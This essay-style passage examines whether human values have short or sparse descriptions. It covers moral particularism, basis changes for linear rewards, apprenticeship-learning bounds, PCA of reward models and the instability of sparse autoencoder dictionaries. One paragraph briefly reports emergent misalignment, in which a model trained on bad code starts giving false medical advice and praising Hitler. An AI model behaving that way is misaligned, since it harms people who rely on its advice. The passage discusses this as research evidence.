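Some counting helps here. Suppose a child hears a yes-or-no verdict on whether each of 100 acts is cruel, and learns the word from these verdicts alone. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of verdicts, so there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ meanings that the child could have ended up with. If we number those meanings, 100 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The pattern therefore has to be short, but only in the child's own representation. The numbered list depends on the child's ability to notice distress, guess intentions and feel sympathy, and a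 Python program for any of those might be enormous. (Real children also hear explanations, which carry more than one bit each.)

So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that there is a pattern, and Garfield is right that it must be short for the person who learns it. Neither point implies that the pattern has a short definition in non-evaluative terms. Both are also compatible with McDowell's view that competence with a moral word depends on sharing other people's interests, feelings and sense of what resembles what. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in colourful clothes who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice what they have in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

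Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and hold that a person of practical wisdom has internalised a "finite and manageable" set of exceptionless principles that covers all of morality. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) disputes this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), some critics object that the argument assumes too much about how far practical wisdom extends, since even a wide-ranging skill can fail in completely new circumstances. The objection matters for extrapolating values to unprecedented situations, because people's competence is evidence for a pattern only in the cases where they are competent.

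### The particularist answer

Jonathan Dancy, the leading moral particularist, doubts that morality depends on general principles. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he argues that people can learn moral concepts from instances even if those instances lack the kind of similarity that a believer in principles requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains a version of the view by comparing "cruelty" with "and". A competent speaker understands "and" in "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?" without tracing all these uses back to a core meaning. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences it can make to what one should do, and can recognise new ones.

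The comparison doesn't show that the range is endless. A dictionary entry for "and" is long, but it stops.

Particularism is a bigger problem for a learner that already has the word. Particularists say that a cruel response is sometimes what the circumstances call for, and that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without being any better for it. If so, the reward function can't give "cruel" or "considerate" a fixed weight. It would need extra terms for combinations of features, as it did when the person wanted helpfulness in advice and obedience elsewhere. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that particularists must deny that any finite formula can take all the reasons in a situation and return the verdict. Values would then have no short definition even in a language with every evaluative word. Few people's values are likely to be that irregular, but the possibility shows that having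 the right words does not by itself make values simple.

### Undefinable, long or unnatural

People who say that cruelty can't be defined may mean that it has no finite definition, no short one, or none that would seem natural to someone who doesn't use the concept. If it has no finite definition, it has no short or natural one either. But a finite definition's length doesn't determine whether it seems natural, so each claim needs its own test.

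If a description of an act and its circumstances never exceeds a million bits, a table that labels every possible description "cruel" or "not cruel" is a finite definition, though it has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ entries. Dancy denies that propositions of this sort are moral principles, since they are too detailed to apply twice, contain all sorts of irrelevancies, and could never guide anyone. All of that is true, but the table is still finite. If descriptions can be of any length, a finite definition might not exist, because there are more ways to sort infinitely many descriptions than there are programs. Even then, a person's verdicts come from a finite brain, and if a computer could in principle simulate that brain, some finite program returns the same verdicts. Someone who still holds that cruelty has no finite definition must mean that real cruelty differs from what any such program would pick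 out. That view is coherent, but it's hard to see what a learner could do about the difference.

It is much more plausible that cruelty has no short definition. "Causing pain" wrongly includes a doctor performing a spinal tap. "Causing pain for fun" leaves out hurting someone by not caring enough to remember to invite them. "Causing or ignoring suffering through enjoyment or indifference" handles both cases, but it would make almost everybody cruel to strangers on other continents. We might add "when one ought to have cared", but "ought" is an evaluative word. The definition also relies on the concepts of suffering, enjoyment and indifference, none of which can be defined briefly in Python. A paragraph in the vocabulary of everyday psychology might get most cases right. Whether that counts as a short definition depends on how many errors we will accept.

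The best-supported claim is that cruelty does not look like a natural category from the outside, and this is probably the closest to what McDowell had in mind. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, illustrate it with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so the grouping makes no sense in physical terms. Likewise, an alien that could not suffer might run a vast program that flagged every cruel act correctly and still find the results arbitrary.

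Length and unnaturalness can come apart, as a few other words show:

| Word | Short definition in physical or chemical terms? | Natural to someone who doesn't share our interests? |
|---|---|---|
| hydrogen | yes | yes |
| jade | yes, "jadeite or nephrite" | no |
| horse | no | yes, to any biologist |
| cruel | almost certainly not | no |

### What the word costs a learner

Suppose a learner is considering two explanations for why a person objects to certain acts: the person objects to cruelty, or only to acts that leave bruises. Say that "cruel" takes a million bits to define in a bare programming language, and "leaves a bruise" takes ten thousand. These numbers are invented, but a large gap is likely if cruelty is anywhere near as complicated as it looks. With these numbers, a learner with a Solomonoff prior in that language starts out favouring the bruise explanation by 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

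The learner could ask about cases where the explanations predict different answers, such as a humiliating remark and a hard but friendly rugby tackle. If the predictions differ as sharply as those of r₁ and r₂ did about money, each answer again supplies about 2.2 bits on average. A person who really objects to cruelty would have to answer about 450,000 such questions to bring the odds to even. If the learner's language instead contains both words, at ten bits each, the odds start even, and ten answers typically bring them to around four million to one in favor of the cruelty explanation.

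The learner still needs the million bits to acquire the word, but it only has to acquire it once. After that, recording that each of 10,000 people objects to cruelty takes ten bits per person. The learner can also work out the word's meaning from books and conversations in which other people call things cruel, not just from the choices of the person whose values are in question. These are far more plentiful than any one person's answers to a questionnaire.

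The learner acquires roughly the community's use of the word this way. But as Väyrynen notes, two people can understand a word in the same sense and still disagree about what it applies to. Two people who both hate cruelty may disagree about whether it's cruel to boil a lobster alive. A learner that gives both of them the same ready-made feature will be wrong about at least one, and it can't find out which by asking more questions about kicking dogs.

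## Sparse and low-dimensional values under a change of coordinates

Suppose a person's reward is a weighted sum of features that a learner can already measure. How sparse the reward is, meaning how few of the weights are non-zero, depends on which features we choose. If we combine the same measurements into new features that carry exactly the same information, the number of non-zero weights can change.

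### A 45-degree rotation

Say that each of an assistant's answers has a score φ₁ for substance and a score φ₂ for style. One person cares only about substance, so r = φ₁ and the weights are (1, 0). Now define two new features:

ψ₁ = (φ₁ − φ₂)/√2 and ψ₂ = (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. ψ₂ measures overall quality, and ψ₁ measures how much the substance exceeds the style. Since φ₁ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂)/√2, the same reward now has two weights of about 0.71 each.

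| Measure | Substance and style | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (number of non-zero weights) | 1 | 2 |
| L1 (sum of absolute weights) | 1 | 1.41 |
| L2 (square root of the sum of squared weights) | 1 | 1 |

By contrast, the values of somebody who cares about overall quality have two nonzero weights in the old features and one in the new. Both pairs of features are ordinary things to ask a rater about, so neither is contrived in the way "grue" is.

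With more features the effect grows. Take 1,024 of them, pair them up, and replace each pair with its scaled sum and difference. Then pair up the results in a new way and repeat, for ten rounds in all. Each round doubles the number of non-zero weights and divides their size by √2, so a single weight of 1 ends up as 1,024 weights of 1/32. The squares still add up to 1, but L1 has risen from 1 to 32, the highest value possible for a reward with an L2 of 1. (A rotation picked at random would typically give about 25.5.)

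Under a Laplace prior with b = 1, that rise lowers the reward's prior density by a factor of e³¹, or about 29 trillion. Under a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight, the density doesn't change. Such a prior is the same in every direction, so it can't express the belief that values are sparse.

### Every reward is sparse in some basis

One might hope to avoid the problem by claiming only that human values are sparse in *some* basis. But that is true of every linear reward:

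1. Take any non-zero reward r(x) = w·φ(x).
2. Make r itself, divided by the length of w, the first coordinate of a new basis.
3. Fill the remaining coordinates with directions at right angles to w and to one another, which is always possible.
4. In the new basis, r has one non-zero weight.

Even a linear reward with random weights depends on only one coordinate if we choose a new basis whose first axis points along the weight vector. This is the linear version of describing somebody as caring only about "worth", where "worth" means everything they value. The change of basis moves the information from the weights into the basis. With 1,024 random weights at 8 bits each, the reward takes 8,192 bits to write down, and describing the first axis of the new basis takes about as many.

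The claim becomes informative again if we fix the basis before we know the reward. Suppose each of 1,024 features has a weight of −1, 0 or 1. There are about 2¹⁶²³ such rewards, and only about 2⁸⁸ of them have ten or fewer non-zero weights. So if we choose the features first and then predict that at most ten will have non-zero weights, we rule out almost all of the possible rewards.

It also regains content if one basis has to serve many people or many tasks, though this takes more people than one might expect. If 1,024 people have linearly independent rewards, we can use those rewards as the coordinates, and then each person has a single non-zero weight. The next person's reward is some mixture of the first 1,024 and will usually need nearly all of them. It would be a striking fact about people if 100,000 of them each needed only five coordinates of the same basis. (Under some conditions,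 data like that even determine what the basis is.)

*LoRe* makes a weaker assumption, that everyone's reward is a mixture of a few shared ones. This requires only that the collection of rewards has a low rank, which is the number of independent reward functions needed to build everybody's. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* shows that if users' weights can be any numbers, we can multiply the shared basis by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse without changing any prediction. The data can therefore determine the space that the basis rewards span, but not the individual basis rewards. We can choose the matrix to give a basis reward any degree of alignment with a concept such as humour.

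### What survives which change

The measures differ in how sensitive they are to recoding. One of them uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. People often call data low-dimensional when a few of these directions account for, say, 95% of the variance.

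| Measure | Rescaling each feature | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Arbitrary nonlinear recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | survives | changes | changes | changes |
| L1 | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| L2 | changes | survives | changes | changes |
| Rank of a collection of rewards | survives | survives | survives | changes |
| Components for 95% of the variance | changes | survives | changes | changes |

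Exact rank depends least on the choice of coordinates. If everyone's weights are mixtures of the same two sets of weights, they will still be mixtures of two sets after any invertible linear map. But noise gives real data full rank, so in practice researchers count the principal components needed to explain most of the variance, and that count depends on units. Suppose people's weights on two independent features vary with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The first component then accounts for 99% of the variance. If we measure the second feature in units ten times as large, its weights grow tenfold, and each component accounts for half.

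Nonlinear recoding is a bigger problem for sparsity because it can leave a reward with no weights to count. If we replace φ₁ with its cube, a reward equal to φ₁ becomes the cube root of the new feature, which can't be written as a weighted sum of the new features.

One could object that rank doesn't need features, since we can compute it from a table of everybody's reward in every situation. That's right, and recoding the situations leaves such a table alone. Recoding the rewards doesn't, though. Suppose each person's reward has the form aφ₁ + bφ₂, so that the rank is 2. Cubing every reward leaves each person's ranking of the options unchanged, but the results are mixtures of φ₁³, φ₁²φ₂, φ₁φ₂² and φ₂³, so the rank can rise to 4. The Bradley–Terry model would rule this out, because choice probabilities depend on the gaps between rewards. So even the rank of a population's values depends on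 an assumption about how people choose. (Potential-based shaping is a separate problem, because it changes the reward and not just its coordinates.)

### What the right basis is worth

The choice of basis still matters, because a learner needs fewer examples with a good one. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied learners that predict a yes-or-no label from d features when only k of them matter. Ng proved that, for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, it is enough for the number of examples to grow with log d times a polynomial in k and a few other quantities, such as the size of the largest weight. Going from a thousand features to a million, with the same few relevant ones, only doubles log d.

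The other half of the result concerns rotation-invariant learners, whose predictions don't change when all the training examples and the test example are rotated in the same way. These include logistic regression with an L2 penalty or no penalty, most support vector machines, and neural networks whose random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. L1-penalised regression and decision trees that split on one feature at a time are not rotation-invariant.

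For any rotation-invariant learner, Ng proved, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds some threshold, and yet the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to reliably get its error rate down to ε. The proof is short:

1. By a standard theorem, for any learner there is some linear rule in d dimensions, and some distribution of inputs, for which it needs on the order of d/ε examples.
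2. Rotate the inputs so that the direction of this rule becomes the first axis. The label now depends on one feature.
3. The learner is rotation-invariant, so it needs as many examples as before.

The second step repeats the triviality argument. It makes a hard problem look sparse, but only a learner that favours the new axes can benefit.

The difference between L1 and L2 was also very large in Ng's simulations, which used ordinary random data rather than the worst case behind the lower bound. With 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the error under L1 barely rose as the total number of features went up to 1,000, while the error under L2 approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. But L1's advantage depends on the basis. Putting the same problem through the ten rounds of rotation raises the number of relevant features from 1 to 1,024. Ng's upper bound grows with a power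 of that number, so it no longer guarantees any saving in training examples.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* extends this to reward models. With n comparisons, the best achievable error shrinks like d/n in general, and like (k/n)·log(d/k) if only k of the d weights are non-zero in a fixed, known feature map. To test this, the researchers froze a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained only the 2,048 weights of the final layer. The L1 penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%. It left about 4.5% of the weights non-zero with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200.

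This is some evidence that the network's own coordinates suit people's choices. But the comparison was with no penalty, and an L2 penalty might have helped too. A sharper test would rotate the 2,048 features at random and refit the weights. If L1 did equally well afterwards, its benefit would not depend on the original coordinates.

When the researchers trained the whole network, the gain fell to 0.9%. In that case, a sparse final layer would be even weaker evidence about people, because training can change the features until one of them is nearly the reward itself.

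### Looking for few dimensions in preference data

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the most detailed evidence for low-dimensional values. Its method, Decomposed Reward Models, takes 550,000 pairs of answers labeled by people or GPT models, runs PCA on the feature differences z (preferred answer minus rejected answer), and uses each component as a reward function. One of the networks used, Gemma-2B-RM, has 2,048 features and so yields 2,048 components.

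The first component scored 73.5% on a general benchmark, about the same as a reward model with a single trained output (73.3%). Others suited particular tastes. One scored 96.4% on humour, against 69.0% for the trained output. Luo and colleagues then combined the first 100 components, setting the weights from five examples of each taste, for an overall accuracy of 90.0% across five tastes, against 71.4% for the trained output. Using more than 100 components added little.

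It is tempting to conclude that preferences have about 100 dimensions instead of 2,048, but two things count against it. The first is how well random directions did. One set of 100, with weights fitted in the same way, reached 84.8%, which is most of the improvement. (On a larger network, directions generated in the same way did slightly worse than the trained output, while the components still did better, so PCA does contribute something.)

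The second is mathematical. PCA works from the average of zzᵀ, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged. So, apart from a correction for the average difference, PCA would find the same directions if every choice had been made by coin flip. People's preferences enter mainly when someone picks the signs and weights afterwards, so the figure of 100 mostly reflects how answers vary inside one network.

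*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B before and after instruction tuning, on 80 pairs of answers, to locate the effects of training on human preferences inside the network. Copying one layer's activations from the tuned model into the original made the original favour the preferred answers more. Chaudhury then used a regression with an L1 penalty to predict this effect from how far each of the 16 layers' activations had moved, and only layer 8 received a non-zero weight.

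The network's architecture determines the list of layers, so this claim of sparsity at least has a fixed basis. But the weight is negative (−0.18), so larger movements in layer 8 went with smaller effects, which fits poorly with the idea that this layer carries the preferences. In another test, the top four components of one layer's activations reproduced essentially the whole effect (161.6 against 160.3). The degree of compression is unclear, because Chaudhury says in the text that the four components account for about 15% of the variance but lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986 in a table. Chaudhury also acknowledges that one model family and part of one dataset are narrow evidence for general conclusions.

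*Reward Basis Decomposition* tests more directly whether people differ along a few dimensions. It models each person's reward as a shared direction plus a personal deviation. On one large dataset, Community Alignment, deleting the personal deviations changed accuracy on new choices by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the deviations were no more useful on PRISM. The method can detect strong differences, since it found opposing preferences that the researchers planted in the PRISM data. But people almost certainly do differ, so it may have missed differences that are weaker or that the network's features encode differently.

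The same researchers found a bug in the published code for *LoRe*. The bug turned rejected answers into Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognise them without learning anything about preferences. Fixing it cut the accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the original reward model's accuracy without personalisation. *LoRe*'s published accuracies are therefore not evidence that a few shared rewards capture most people's preferences.

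### Ten dimensions or a thousand

The forum essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* draws on both Luo and colleagues and Chaudhury. It argues that human values are learnable only because evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. On this view, people's inconsistency is a hopeful sign, because lossy compression would produce it.

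To show what is at stake, the essay uses a bound from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert, such as a driver, and tries to perform about as well. It knows the features but not the weights. Abbeel and Ng proved that it is enough to watch m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2d/δ).

Here d is the number of features, ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward, δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γ is the discount factor. The essay sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, and compares 10 features with 1,000.

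| Bound | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.99 | 108 million | 191 million |

The essay concludes from the second row that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, and that low-dimensional values would cut that number by a factor of about 200. But Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are *enough*, and a learner might need far fewer.

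The last row comes from a later bound by Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2d/δ)

Here ε′ is a third of ε if we ignore some other sources of error. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm, so going from 10 to 1,000 features raises the bound by a factor of about 1.8. After an exchange with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believe the same improvement applies to the earlier algorithm.

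The improvement depends on the basis, because both bounds assume that the absolute weights sum to at most 1 in the given features. The error in a weighted sum is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest error in any one feature, so when that sum is 1, the learner only has to estimate each feature's average to a fixed precision. The rotated reward from earlier has 1,024 weights of 1/32, so its absolute weights sum to 32. Each estimate then has to be 32 times as precise, which takes 32² = 1,024 times as many demonstrations and brings back the factor of d. The essay's warning is therefore somewhat justified for values that are dense in the learner's features, but much less so for values that merely involve many features.

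Neither bound guarantees that the learner discovers what the expert values. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm matches the expert's performance on the true reward function but may never recover the function itself.

The essay also proposes testing whether predictions of people's choices improve quickly up to about 150 comparisons and then level off, as they should if values have around ten dimensions. This would be worth trying, but the point where they level off would again depend on the features. If one feature already tracked the person's overall verdict, predictions would level off almost immediately, however complicated the verdict was.

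### One direction for "elephant"

A commenter on the essay cites emergent misalignment as further evidence. In emergent misalignment, a language model trained to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. A few directions in the network's activations, often just one, control much of this behaviour. The commenter infers that a model's understanding of morality depends on an extremely small subspace.

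Another commenter objects that such models probably also have only one direction, or very few, for "elephant". Still, nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number measures how strongly the present topic involves elephants, and it is useful only to a network that already represents what elephants are. Likewise, a direction for goodness shows where the model places something on a scale of goodness, but not how complicated the scale is. The objection is correct and, given the triviality argument, unsurprising. Any linear reward can be a single coordinate, so finding a coordinate for goodness doesn't show how long its definition is.

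The first commenter concedes that the direction doesn't describe goodness by itself, and suggests that the description lies in the weights the direction interacts with. But the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, take up only 8 gigabytes. They also store everything else the model has learned, so a decent approximation of goodness must take up less than that. The commenter also guesses that in a PCA of people's ratings of actions, fewer than ten components would explain most of the variance.

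Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, which is 64,000 times the invented figure of a million bits for "cruel". The reply therefore gives a very high upper bound on the description length of values, and only if the model's moral judgements are good enough. The guess about ten components could also be right, which would mean that people's ratings vary along a few scales, each of which might still take millions of bits to define.

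Another comment challenges the evolutionary argument. Even if the reward circuits in the brain stem are fairly simple, people also learn their values from experience, which is extremely detailed, so a short reward function puts no useful limit on the length of the values a brain ends up with. This seems right, and it means the bottleneck explains little.

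## Whether sparse data can single out one dictionary of features

We can make any linear reward sparse by choosing a suitable basis, so a claim that values are sparse needs a basis chosen without looking at the values. Dictionary learning is probably the best hope of finding one. It searches a large dataset, such as photographs or a language model's activations, for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that every data point can be built from just a few of them. The amounts of each direction in a data point are that point's code. This process doesn't use anyone's values, so if the data allowed only one such dictionary, nobody could say that the researcher had picked it to make the values sparse.

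Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of data allow only one dictionary of features. It is much less clear that language models produce such data.

### The objective

Let x be a data point with n coordinates, D a matrix whose m columns are the directions in the dictionary, and z the code of x. Dictionary learning searches for the D and the codes that minimise

Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ·S(z),

where the sum runs over all the data. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and S(z) is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse, usually the L1 norm. The number λ sets how much error we will accept for a sparser code. The columns of D also need a maximum length. Otherwise we could double every column and halve every code, which would leave the reconstruction alone and cut the penalty by half.

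If λ were zero, we could rotate the directions, rotate the codes to compensate, and reconstruct the data exactly as well as before. The sparsity penalty makes some dictionaries better than others. We also need the penalty to select a code for each data point, because m is usually larger than n, which gives each point many possible codes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't search for each code separately. It computes the code with a one-layer network and then rebuilds the data point from it:

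z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to make x̂ close to x. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. A latent is one of these columns together with its entry in z. In a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty keeps most of the others small. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed.

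### When sparse data fix the dictionary

Suppose first that every data point uses just one direction. The points then lie on a few lines through the origin. Those lines are the dictionary, and anyone who plotted the data would find the same ones.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a version of this for codes with up to k non-zero entries. It needs two conditions:

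- Different codes of this kind never produce the same data point. This holds when any 2k columns of D are linearly independent.
- For every possible choice of k directions, the data include k + 1 points that combine those directions in random amounts.

Then, with probability 1, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with codes this sparse is D with its columns reordered and rescaled. The reason is easy to picture when k is 2. The points that combine directions 1 and 2 fill one plane, and those that combine directions 1 and 3 fill another. Any other dictionary has to produce the same two planes, which cross along direction 1.

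The remaining freedom is nearly harmless for our purposes. Reordering and rescaling don't change how many non-zero weights a reward has, though rescaling changes their L1 norm. (SAEs usually remove that freedom by giving every column length 1.)

With six directions and k = 2, there are 15 pairs, so 45 data points are enough. For an SAE with 4,096 directions and k = 40, which is small by current standards, the same formula gives about 10⁹⁸ data points. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but nobody can use this theorem to certify a real SAE.

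Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that when the condition on codes fails, training runs that find exactly the same dictionary can still encode the same answer differently. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for substance, one for style, and two for mixtures of them, (2, 1) and (1, 2). An answer with three units of each quality can be encoded as 3 × substance + 3 × style or as the sum of the two mixtures. Both codes have two non-zero entries, so they are equally sparse.

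They also prove that two SAEs will end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct the data well, the latents that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and the data contain enough different combinations of latents in enough different amounts. Other recent theorems relax different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that explains the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features if they are so rare that two are hardly ever active at once, which is close to the earlier example of the spokes of the wheel.

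All of these theorems assume that the data are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions. They give no reason to think that a language model's activations have this form.

### Independent factors

Another approach assumes that the factors behind the data vary independently, and doesn't require them to be sparse. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the factors are non-Gaussian and the data are linear mixtures of them, independent component analysis can recover the factors, again up to order and scale.

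It fails for Gaussian factors, and the formulas show why. For two independent factors, the joint densities are proportional to

e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) if both are Gaussian, and

e^(−(|z₁| + |z₂|)) if both have a Laplace distribution.

The Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the data is a round cloud. It looks the same after a 45-degree turn, so we can't recover the original axes from it. The Laplace cloud is a diamond with its corners on the axes, so turning it visibly changes it. L2 and L1 penalties differ in the same way, but here the difference is a fact about the data that anyone can check, whereas a prior on a person's weights is an assumption.

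Things get much worse when the factors can combine nonlinearly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any two or more independent factors there are infinitely many ways to recode them so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old. One recipe goes like this:

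1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian cloud, which doesn't change its distribution.
4. Undo the first two steps.

For any process that turns the old factors into data, another process turns the new factors into the same data, so we can't tell from the data which factors are the real ones. This is Goodman's exchange of "green" and "grue" with continuous quantities, since we can define each set of factors in terms of the other.

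Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods and 50 random seeds for each setting. They knew the true factors of each image, such as its shape and position. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and there was apparently no way to identify the good runs without the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have, and that this structure might lead training to favour the right factors. Sparse linear combination is one such structure. The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries are consistent with the impossibility theorem because they assume more about the data, and someone has to judge whether the data meet that assumption.

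### Six latents or nine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use a small example to explain why the sparsest code may not be the one we want. Suppose a network represents objects in three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two are active for any object. Another has nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one is active at a time.

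A sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary over the six-latent one. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the L1 penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with the six-latent dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, with the nine-latent one.

Now suppose we want to describe what people like, using weights on the latents.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
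| Latents active for each object | 2 | 1 |
| Non-zero weights for "likes blue things" | 1 | 3 |
| Non-zero weights for "likes blue things, and likes squares" | 2 | 5 |
| Non-zero weights for "likes only blue squares" | not a weighted sum | 1 |

To see why the last reward isn't a weighted sum of the six, notice that any such sum gives an object one number for its colour plus another for its shape. So it must satisfy

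r(blue square) + r(red circle) = r(blue circle) + r(red square).

For someone who likes only blue squares, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.

The dictionary that encodes the data more sparsely therefore does not always encode values more sparsely. With 50 colours and 50 shapes, the dictionary of colour-shape combinations still uses one latent per object, but it needs 50 non-zero weights to record that somebody likes blue.

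This affects what a learner predicts. Suppose a person chose blue squares over red squares in 88% of many comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 2. A learner with six latents puts the gap between "blue" and "red", so it predicts that the person will also choose a blue circle over a red one 88% of the time. A learner with nine latents puts the gap between "blue square" and "red square". An L1 penalty then keeps the weights on the circles at zero, so this learner predicts 50% for circles.

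The same thing happens with the person who wanted an assistant to be helpful in advice and obedient with money. If the latents are "advice", "helpful" and "obedient", the rival hypothesis r₁ (helpfulness everywhere) has one non-zero weight, and r₂ (what the person wants) can't be written as a weighted sum of them. If the latents are combinations, such as "helpful advice" and "obedient handling of money", r₁ and r₂ have two non-zero weights each, and a sparsity penalty no longer favours either.

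None of this contradicts Hillar and Sommer, who compare only dictionaries of the same size. The example also depends on its colours and shapes being either present or absent. If an object could be more or less blue and, independently, more or less square, a single "blue square" latent could only strengthen or weaken both qualities together. It couldn't reproduce a pale but perfect square, so the nine-latent code would no longer fit the data. Many of the features people care about are closer to the on-off kind; a promise, for example, is usually either kept or broken. The example also leaves out six of the 15 possible pairs of latents, since nothing in it is both red and blue, or both a circle and a square.

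### Larger dictionaries and different seeds

Leask and colleagues looked for something like this in real SAEs. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google.

Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because the stitched SAE now counted the same information twice. Some of these resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

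They then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions in the dictionary of a large GPT-2 SAE. It reconstructed each direction from about four latents on average. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked it to choose the matching direction from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

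This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are combinations, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the directions it reconstructed. The unexplained variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

The size of an SAE is at least a choice that researchers know they are making. The random seed, which sets the weights before training starts, ought not to matter at all. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and saw the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of one SAE with those of the other, one to one, so as to make the matched pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner whether they compared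 how the SAEs detect it or how they write it back, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The unmatched share fell slowly as more seeds were added, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

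Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or more active latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

If someone's reward had non-zero weights on ten latents in one of the Llama dictionaries, and those latents were typical, only about three would have a counterpart in the other dictionary. That dictionary might still be able to express the same reward in another way, but there would be no reason to expect ten weights to be enough.

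Training can miss a true dictionary that exists, so these results don't quite rule one out. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima. Nelson and colleagues made artificial data from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions, and the standard TopK SAE still learned very different dictionaries from different seeds, with an average similarity of 0.61 after the best possible matching.

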